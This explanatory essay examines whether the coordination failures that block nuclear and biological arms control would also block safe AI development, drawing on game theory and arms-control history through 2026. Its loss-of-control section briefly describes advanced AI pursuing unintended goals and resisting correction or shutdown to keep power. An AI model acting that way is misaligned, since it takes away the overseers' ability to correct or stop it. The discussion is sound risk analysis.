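# Whether coordination failures that block arms control also block safe AI development

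## What is the consistency objection, and which argument does it answer?

The consistency objection answers the technological-exit argument, which favors building advanced artificial intelligence quickly because of the threat from nuclear and biological weapons. According to that argument, states will never agree to control these weapons, a catastrophe will follow sooner or later, and only AI far more capable than humans can remove the danger. The objection is that states which cannot agree about weapons probably cannot agree about AI safety either. Pessimism about arms control (agreed limits between states on making, holding, testing or using weapons) would then also undermine the hope that AI will be developed safely.

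The dispute belongs to the study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Much of its vocabulary comes from the theory of arms races.

### The exit argument and an early reply

Macias (2023) makes a blunt version of the exit argument in *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that a financial or ecological crisis would not end civilisation by itself, but would make war more likely, and any war between nuclear powers can escalate. If the yearly risk of nuclear war never falls, an accident or a political blunder will eventually set off the weapons. At a risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of nuclear war reaches 50% within about 140 years.

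Macias saw two ways out. The first was slow social change. Wealth in industrial economies comes more from skill and technology than from land, so there is less to gain from conquest, and trade and contact between elites give countries more to lose from war. This seemed to be working from 1991 to the mid-2010s. Then Xi Jinping replaced collective leadership in China with personal rule, Russia invaded Ukraine, and North Korea built up a nuclear arsenal. Macias concluded that "human institutions have an error margin clearly above what is tolerable" for the nuclear age. The remaining way out was technology, above all a superhuman AI that Macias hoped would govern better than people do. Macias therefore advised speeding up, and challenged anyone who favours a ban on such AI to propose another way out.

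The pessimism here goes well beyond treaties. Macias distrusts human institutions in general, and human institutions would also have to build the AI.

Jackson Wagner replied under the essay the next day, agreeing that civilisation today looks "woefully inadequate to safely handle either nuclear weapons or advanced AI technology" for very long. Wagner applied to both technologies the low opinion of human institutions that Macias had applied to only one. This was an early and informal statement of the consistency objection, though Wagner's main point was that AI is probably the greater danger, so an extra decade of nuclear risk would be worth accepting in exchange for more research on making AI safe.

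Wagner also put some hope in new institutions, such as governments that rely partly on prediction markets. Macias asked how anyone would export an ideal republic from Switzerland to Russia, China and North Korea, against "entrenched and ruthless political elites". That is a fair question, but it also applies to any agreement on AI, since the same elites would be parties to it.

### Superintelligence and loss of control

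Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. A superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. It could follow soon after AGI, because capable systems can help design their successors.

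Loss of control is an outcome in which advanced AI pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it. Even without any malice in the machine, this could happen because developers specify a goal badly. Training may also instil a different goal from the one they specified, since it rewards behaviour and many goals produce the same behaviour. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and harder to reach after a shutdown, which would give a capable system a reason to resist correction. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat loss of control as a public harm that falls on both the developer and its rival.

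### The objection in numbered form

1. The technological-exit argument depends on the assumption that states cannot agree to control nuclear and biological weapons.
2. Advanced AI lowers the total risk of catastrophe only if its developers build it safely.
3. Safe development needs agreement between rivals.
4. Whatever blocks agreement on weapons also blocks agreement on AI.

If the pessimism about weapons is correct, rivals will not agree on AI (premise 4), so they will not develop it safely (premise 3), and the AI route does not lower the total risk (premise 2). A defender of the exit argument could relax the pessimism enough to expect an agreement on AI. But premise 4 also implies that if the obstacles can be overcome for AI, they are not decisive for weapons. Political control of weapons then becomes possible again, and the gamble on AI loses its main justification.

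The objection is a test of consistency. A person could accept all four premises and conclude that both routes are hopeless, because the premises don't show that arms control will succeed. The dilemma also looks weaker than it would if pessimism were all or nothing, because pessimism comes in degrees.

### What rivals would have to agree on

"Agreement" in premise 3 can mean an agreement on AI safety standards or an agreement to slow or halt AI development. Safety standards are tests that a developer must pass and precautions it must take before training or releasing a system. They set conditions on development without stopping it. Under a slowdown or halt, the parties agree to develop AI more slowly or to stop at some level of capability, which is a more demanding commitment.

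The objection is weaker if standards are enough. A state gives up little by adopting good tests, and it has its own reason to want them, because it would suffer if it lost control of its own system. Rendall and colleagues note that proposals for international control of AI face some of the obstacles that long frustrated the control of atomic energy, but they think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other initiatives fail. A slowdown, by contrast, requires each side to hold back in the belief that the other is doing the same, as arms control does, so premise 4 is easier to defend in that case.

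How much standards can achieve without a halt depends on how hard the technical problem is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, think that nobody has the technical ability to build superintelligence safely. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on the book's companion website, they add that even a single international project would need a ban everywhere else to have enough time. If they are right, standards without a halt achieve very little. Defenders of the exit argument, though, cannot ask for a permanent halt, because that would leave the weapons in place and close the exit. They need either standards or a temporary slowdown.

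### Two ways for agreement to fail

A coordination failure is an outcome worse for all parties than one they could have reached by acting together. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, has two simple models of how rivals end up with such an outcome. In each cell of the two tables below, the first number is the payoff to the state on the left and the second is the payoff to its rival.

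In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, uses building nuclear weapons as its example. A state that builds loses 1 point, and if it builds alone, it also takes 2 points from the other.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
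|---|---|---|
| **State refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **State builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the rival refrains, a side gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If the rival builds, that side gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining. So both build and end at −1, the bottom-right cell, when they could have had 0. This is the coordination failure. A promise to refrain does not help by itself, since each side gains by breaking it.

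A stag hunt is a situation in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and defects only if it expects defection. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma and apply it to a race for superintelligence, with payoffs like these:

| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
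|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, because it gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. A state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and fear alone can lead to racing. The parties lack assurance, so verification, the means of checking that others are keeping an agreement, is central.

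Some races fit neither game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race in which two players earned 2 each per round if both chose the unsafe option and 1 each if both played safe. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Both players prefer the race, so there is no coordination failure within a single round. Over the whole race, however, the players did face a dilemma if the risk that built up from unsafe play could exceed about 13%, because they then earned more in total if both played safe.

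### Where the replies attack

Some people who want superintelligence soon are not pessimists about arms control, and for them premise 1 is false. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is mostly ordinary mortality, which kills 170,000 people a day. Bostrom supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. An immediate launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone then raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. The calculation counts only the interests of people who already exist. Avoiding war and countering new bioweapons are further benefits, but the argument would still hold if arms control succeeded completely. A historian who points to weapons treaties that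 worked is instead disputing the pessimism itself, which does not rescue the exit argument.

Premise 2 seems to be widely accepted. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that AI that was both safe and powerful could help avert other catastrophes. But "safe" has to mean safe enough relative to the alternative. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, wrote that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined, and tends to raise it if not. Macias thought the existing danger was so great that humanity should "recklessly gamble for resurrection".

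Wagner calculated that a nuclear risk of perhaps 0.5% a year comes to about 15% by 2053, and was not sure that AI was the smaller danger over the same period. If a successful AI removed the nuclear risk at once and completely, and the two catastrophes were equally bad, the gamble would break even at a 15% chance of AI catastrophe. Wagner doubted that they were equally bad, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Macias answered that the survivors would live under military regimes in frequent nuclear conflict, and that one of those regimes would eventually build AGI for war.

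A third group accepts that rivals will not agree but denies that they need to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024, in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, and pointed to the record of climate treaties, which he considered a much easier problem. He is consistently pessimistic about treaties, and he avoids the objection by rejecting premise 3. He argues that the United States should build up a lead (the time by which it is ahead of the next developer) and use part of that time for safety work. Macias argued similarly in the comments, urging the Western democracies to build AGI soon because they were the best available builders. Wagner, who voiced the objection early on, did not hold premise 3 in its strict form either, and wanted the West to pause for a few years and then work on safety for a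 decade, expecting it still to be ahead of China at the end.

The remaining replies deny premise 4, mostly by arguing that AI and nuclear weapons present states with different games. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple model. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *D* the cost of doom and *p* the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, both get 0. Building while the rival pauses is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is positive only if *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it, where an agreement to pause can be stable. For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%. Roussel and colleagues use a more detailed model to reach a related conclusion, that each state has its own reason to pause if states put the cost of losing control high enough.

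In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) makes the point without mathematics. The heads of several leading AI companies say that AI poses a huge risk, and Grace asks what exactly prevents them from arranging a mutual pause. One commenter on the piece suggested that some of these leaders may hold their power only as long as they deliver progress in AI.

Differences between the technologies can also support the objection. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out to rebut the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that a state can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. A state that held back while its rival secretly succeeded would have nothing to retaliate with. If Ash is right, agreement is harder to reach on AI than on weapons, and pessimism about arms control applies even more strongly to AI.

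## Have states failed to limit nuclear and biological weapons?

The first premise of the consistency objection, taken from the technological-exit argument, is that states cannot agree to control nuclear and biological weapons. People who hold this view can point to many failures, but the failures are of quite different kinds. Rivals may never reach an agreement, or may reach one without verification. A party may also break an agreement, or let it lapse after it has worked for years.

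The difference matters for the exit argument because a treaty that held for fifteen years and then lapsed shows that rivals can agree and that they may later stop. Deep pessimism would be reasonable if they had never agreed on anything. Even a broken treaty may have left the world with fewer weapons than it would otherwise have had.

### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the clearest case of rivals failing to reach any agreement. Only the United States had the bomb, and the United Nations had just set up a commission to bring atomic energy under control. Advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. They doubted that inspectors could police such plants in national hands, because the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or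 material for a bomb. If the authority alone could run them, finding a national plant would be enough to prove a violation.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added that violators should be punished and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto that punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. Within days, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: states would first ban the bomb and destroy all existing stocks within three months, then work out the controls. The veto would stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

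Each side feared being vulnerable while the other's plan was carried out. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb programme and open its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would have had to disarm under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. Historians disagree about how much the veto clause mattered. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he might well have refused a milder plan too.

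Baruch, though, proposed international ownership of a whole industry, with enforcement that no great power could stop. No later arms treaty has required as much. His plan's failure is good evidence that rivals will not hand a decisive technology to a common authority, but weaker evidence that they will reject more modest limits.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were four at the time. There are nine today, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook. They are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

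The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is part of the explanation. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear plants. In return, the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Almost every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did. North Korea is the only state to have left the treaty and built the bomb. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

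Some states have also given up nuclear weapons. South Africa secretly built six bombs, took them apart and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on their territory by 1996.

The treaty does not necessarily explain why there are nine nuclear states rather than the twenty Kennedy warned of. Some of the states he had in mind may never have wanted the bomb badly, and others, such as South Korea and Taiwan, gave up their programmes under American pressure. The lower number also does not show that Kennedy was wrong about the danger, because he was describing what might happen if efforts to prevent it failed. Still, anyone who predicted in 1963 that states would never restrain the spread of the bomb would have been wrong.

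Inspections have had mixed results. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme for years while apparently a member in good standing, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency responded in 1997 with stronger inspection rights, but members can choose whether to accept them. Iran agreed in 2015 to cap its uranium enrichment, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it complied. The United States nevertheless left the deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the caps. The United States and Israel have since tried to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate the programme away, so far without success, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes.

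The nuclear powers have done worst on their own side of the treaty's bargain, which is to move towards giving up the bomb in exchange for other states going without it. Members review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, called this a further blow to the bargain on which the treaty rests.

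### From SALT to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their largest arsenals in a series of treaties that began with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

| Treaty | Main limit | Means of checking | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers | Satellites | Ran out in 1977; both sides kept to it informally |
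| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Satellites | Never ratified; the United States dropped the limits in 1986 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections on site | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of a breach |
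| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Inspections on site, exchanges of data | Ran out in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Up to 18 inspections a year, exchanges of data | Ran out in February 2026 |

The early treaties did little to shrink the arsenals. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile, and the world total kept climbing. It peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen by more than four-fifths, to about 12,187, by the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date.

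Kristensen and colleagues warn against crediting recent treaties with the cuts in nuclear arsenals, since the great majority came in the 1990s. START I accounts for some of those cuts, but governments made others without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar pledge within days. Neither leader provided for verification. The Cold War was ending, and each government wanted to get rid of weapons that had become a burden, some of which were in places where it might lose control of them.

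The decline is due partly to arms control and partly to the political change that made arms control easy. The record only partly supports the pessimistic view that states disarm when they have stopped being rivals, which is when disarmament matters least. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT I while the United States was fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam, and the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles came only four years after one of the tensest periods of the Cold War.

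The Soviet Union also breached the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. American satellites found the radar in 1983. The Soviet Union denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then tore the radar down. The treaty survived because the United States could see the breach and still had an interest in keeping the agreement. By contrast, the United States left the 1987 treaty after accusing Russia of breaching it with a cruise missile that had too long a range, which Russia denied.

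New START had the tightest limits on long-range weapons. In March 2023 the United States declared 1,419 deployed warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. Both numbers were within the limits in the table. But the two sides had paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though he said Russia would stay within the limits. The treaty therefore had no working verification in its last three years.

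### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed a single extension, which the parties had used in 2021. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of the *Arms Control Wonk* podcast, Jeffrey Lewis says that Washington and Moscow have no arms limit between them for the first time since either the Reagan years or the early Nixon years, depending on whether one counts the treaty on missile defence (Lewis and Stein, 2026).

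Putin had offered to keep respecting the central limits for a year. Lewis and Stein discuss a press report that American envoys had instead reached a handshake agreement with the Russians to stay within the limits for six months while the two sides began talks on a new treaty. Lewis thought little of this agreement because, without inspections or agreed definitions, he argued, each side could decide for itself what counted as a deployed weapon and could quietly load more warheads onto its existing missiles.

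If the handshake existed, it had not led to a binding replacement for the treaty by December 2026. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that six months after the treaty expired, Washington had rejected Moscow's offer, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two governments were not talking, according to a source. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), also wrote that Trump had rejected the offer and had not tried to negotiate a successor before the treaty expired.

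According to Perry World House, the two main obstacles to keeping the treaty alive were Russia's war in Ukraine and American doubts that an arsenal sized for Russia alone would be enough as China's grew. Its researchers think nobody is likely to rebuild the old treaty system now that there are three large nuclear powers with unresolved disputes.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook, reports that the world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired long ago. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year to 9,745. China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to about 620. SIPRI adds that even if China passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either the United States or Russia has now. France ordered an increase in its arsenal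 in March 2026 and will no longer publish the arsenal's size. The end of New START also ended the public release of official data on American and Russian deployments, which makes such estimates less certain.

### The Shenzhen summit

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

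When Trump, Xi and Putin released their joint peace declaration, they set no timetable and announced no talks on reducing arsenals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin told reporters that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Its statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" was first used by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated the statement on 3 January 2022, and that 52 days later Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use.

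Kimball notes that the same three states, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without any tangible result on arms control. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or among the three, though the summit might bring a detailed look at the subject closer, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). Yuri Ushakov, an aide to Putin, was slightly more positive on 25 November, saying that the three foreign ministries would keep working on the questions from Shenzhen and might return to nuclear risk, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026).

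China has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but its position may be less fixed than it looks. In the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xiaodon Liang observes that Xi did not repeat this condition in his published remarks. Trump had said on television that morning that the Chinese would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and that this was hard for him to do. His is the only account of such an offer, so it is uncertain whether Beijing made one. Giving up 2,000 warheads would reduce the American military stockpile from about 3,700 to 1,700, still nearly three times China's present number. The last formal American-Chinese meeting on nuclear arms control took place in November 2023, although officials have met quietly this year to discuss American allegations that China has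 resumed nuclear testing.

### The biological convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its nearly 190 member states from developing, producing or stockpiling any germs or toxins as weapons. It gives them no means of checking each other's compliance. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, but the accused state or one of its allies may hold a veto there.

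The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians, broke it. In the years after signing, it expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. They worked with anthrax, plague and smallpox, largely behind the front of a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people downwind. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the convention gave them no right to inspect the plant. The West learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

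Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch a determined cheat, because a small laboratory can make a dangerous quantity of a germ and then clean up. They also said the visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defence research. The talks collapsed, and members did not negotiate on verification for the next two decades.

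Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) resumed efforts to strengthen it in 2022, when they created a working group. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, describes how the group decides by consensus, which lets any one delegation hold up the rest. By the eve of the August session, Iran and Russia had both raised objections, while the vast majority supported the direction of the draft. The United States also raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, and it was the only delegation to speak against taking money from non-member donors such as the European Union.

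By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, as Guthrie wrote in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Under the usual diplomatic practice, however, no delegation has to stand by any paragraph unless the group adopts the whole text. The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he remained optimistic, but that without an agreement the whole process might implode. Some individual delegates had begun to wonder aloud whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thought the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be an obvious choice.

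Even if members agree on the draft in December, the Biological Weapons Convention will still have no inspectors. The draft would create one body to give scientific advice and another to help members cooperate on peaceful biology. It also lists topics that further discussions on verification might cover. In 2025 Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the convention, but members have not agreed on any such system.

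Biological weapons have nevertheless not become as widespread over the past half-century as many people feared, and Guthrie gives the convention much of the credit. This is plausible but hard to test. Armies had military reasons to doubt the value of germs, which spread unpredictably and act slowly. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before a treaty required it. Without inspections, nobody knows how many secret programmes there are, though the US government believes that Russia and North Korea have them today.

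Biological weapons support premise 1 of the exit argument better than nuclear weapons do. The treaty's members have agreed on a ban but cannot check whether it is being followed, and the treaty binds only states, while a small group might one day be able to make a dangerous germ. The working group's chair opened the August session by warning about recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. AI, which the exit argument proposes as the way out of the danger, is therefore also adding to it.

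### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the same kind of ban but with verification. Its members declare their stocks and factories. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the weapons being destroyed and keep visiting chemical plants to check that no one is making new weapons. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on the other's territory, although no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

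Eight states declared stocks of chemical weapons, about 72,300 tonnes in total, and have destroyed all of them under inspection. Russia, which had the most, finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last stocks in Kentucky in July 2023. Both missed the final deadline of 2012 by years, but rivals did agree to give up an entire class of weapon and carried out the agreement.

The figure covers only what states declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back and went on using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for several attacks, including one with chlorine that killed 43 people in the town of Douma in April 2018. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell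 in December 2024, the OPCW said it suspected chemical weapons activity at more than 100 sites, far more than Syria had declared. The British government says Russia, which had reported destroying its own stockpile, used a nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, which Russia denies.

Inspectors made it much harder to cheat on the Soviet scale and gave the other members evidence of who was responsible, but they did not prevent cheating. Enforcement was weaker than inspection. In November 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint investigation into the attacks in Syria. The veto let Russia protect its ally, just as the Soviet Union had insisted on being able to protect itself from the authority Baruch had proposed.

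A defender of premise 1 might reply that states gave up chemical weapons because the weapons were of little use against a modern army. That is probably part of the reason, and it would mean that the success does not carry over to nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers value highly. But it does not explain the contrast with the biological convention, because states had similar doubts about the military value of biological weapons and still could not agree on inspectors.

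### Were earlier pessimists wrong?

Some very able people have been more pessimistic about nuclear weapons than Macias. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory and design the bomb, thought a war with the Soviet Union was nearly inevitable. He favoured attacking first while the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, or had far more of them. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that a thermonuclear war within ten years was a mathematical certainty unless the powers cut their arsenals sharply. The powers made no such cuts, and no thermonuclear war took place in those ten years.

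The economist Thomas Schelling recalled Snow's warning in his Nobel lecture of December 2005, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, and added that nobody at the time seemed to find it extravagant. The lecture is about the fact that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even where one might have helped. Israel did not use one against the Egyptian armies that crossed into the Sinai desert in 1973, although there were few civilians nearby. The Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using one.

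Schelling's explanation is that governments came to observe a tradition of not using nuclear weapons. Leaders came to treat every nuclear weapon as different in kind, even though a small one need not do more damage than a large conventional bombardment. Everybody can recognise the line between no use and some use, and once a state crosses it there is no obvious place to stop. Each year without use made the next use more shocking. Rivals therefore limited the most important thing about nuclear weapons, their use, without a treaty on it. Verification was hardly a problem, because everyone would know at once if a state broke the rule.

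Any fair account of how far political control has succeeded would include this tradition, which the exit argument tends to leave out. Von Neumann's case also shows the harm that pessimism can do. If Washington had taken his advice, it would have started the war he thought could not be avoided. People have so far survived the danger he wanted to escape without the desperate gamble he proposed.

Some argue that states have avoided nuclear war by luck. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense at the time, later said that luck had prevented nuclear war in the crisis. In September 1983,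 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more.

No nuclear war has occurred in the 77 years since the first Soviet test. If the chance of nuclear war in each year is *r*, and the years are independent, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years is (1 − *r*) to the power of 77. At 5% a year that is about 2%, so the record is strong evidence against a risk as high as Snow's. At 1% a year it is about 46%, and at the 0.5% that Macias used it is about 68%, so the record would be unsurprising if Macias were right, and also if the true risk were far lower. A war that killed everyone would have left nobody to observe the record, but most nuclear wars would leave survivors, so this changes the estimate only a little.

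The constant-risk model also doesn't fully account for luck and policy. Arkhipov and Petrov were lucky exceptions in a dangerous system, but within a year of the Cuban crisis, the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line between their capitals and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Because the risk in any one year depends partly on what governments do, neither a calm period nor an alarming one is a safe basis for a 140-year projection.

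### A narrower premise

Taken literally, premise 1 is false. Rival states have agreed to limit nuclear weapons, to stop most other states from acquiring them, and to ban biological and chemical weapons. Some of those agreements had inspectors, and several held for decades between governments that distrusted each other.

The record supports a more limited conclusion. States have never removed the nuclear danger or come close to it. Despite cuts, more than 12,000 warheads remain, and 2,100 to 2,200 of them are ready to launch at short notice. States have no way to verify the ban on biological weapons. A great power can leave an agreement when it wants to, as the United States did with the treaty limiting missile defence and Russia did in practice with New START. As of December 2026, no treaty limits the size of any nuclear arsenal, and the three largest powers have promised each other only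 to hold talks.

The premise therefore becomes that rivals can reduce the danger from these weapons for a time, but can't be relied on to eliminate it or to keep the limits in place. This is still pessimistic enough to give the technological-exit argument a starting point. But superintelligence must now be compared with the danger that remains when states agree on some limits, break some and let others lapse, rather than with a world in which political control achieves nothing. The consistency objection also carries less pessimism over to AI, since a record of partial and temporary agreements gives no reason to rule out a similar one on AI.

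## How much more dangerous does AI become when rivals race?

The consistency objection is serious only if rivals who race build much less safe AI than rivals who coordinate. If racing raised the chance of losing control from 20% to 21%, a failure to agree would add little risk, and the technological-exit argument would still hold. If racing raised the chance from 10% to 50%, the exit would depend on an agreement.

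Nobody has measured how much more dangerous a race makes AI, because nobody has built a superintelligence. Researchers have instead argued about how haste affects safety work, built mathematical models of races and, in a few cases, had people play simplified versions.

### What haste does to safety work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that a country races if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. They give several reasons why this would make the result less safe. The simplest is that researchers would have done less safety work by the time AI reaches each level of capability. If racing doubled the speed of development, each generation of AI systems would be the most advanced for half as long, so researchers would have half as long to study it, and to use it as an assistant, before a more capable one replaced it.

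Safety depends on how much safety research people have done by the time AI becomes dangerous, not by a particular date. Slowing AI could therefore still make it safer, even if safety research advances mainly because AI advances and would slow with it, as defenders of speed often argue.

The argument implies that racing makes AI more dangerous, but not by how much. Racing does little harm if half the safety work would be enough. Slowing to half the speed may not help much if the technical problem needs a century of work. Racing matters most when the problem is hard but solvable in the extra time that coordination would provide.

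Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much of safety research tests AI for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. A bad test result is useful only to a developer willing to stop, and a developer in a race has the strongest reason to carry on. Addressing other dangers, such as misuse by whoever controls the AI, requires laws and political bargains, which take time and public debate, while a race encourages secrecy.

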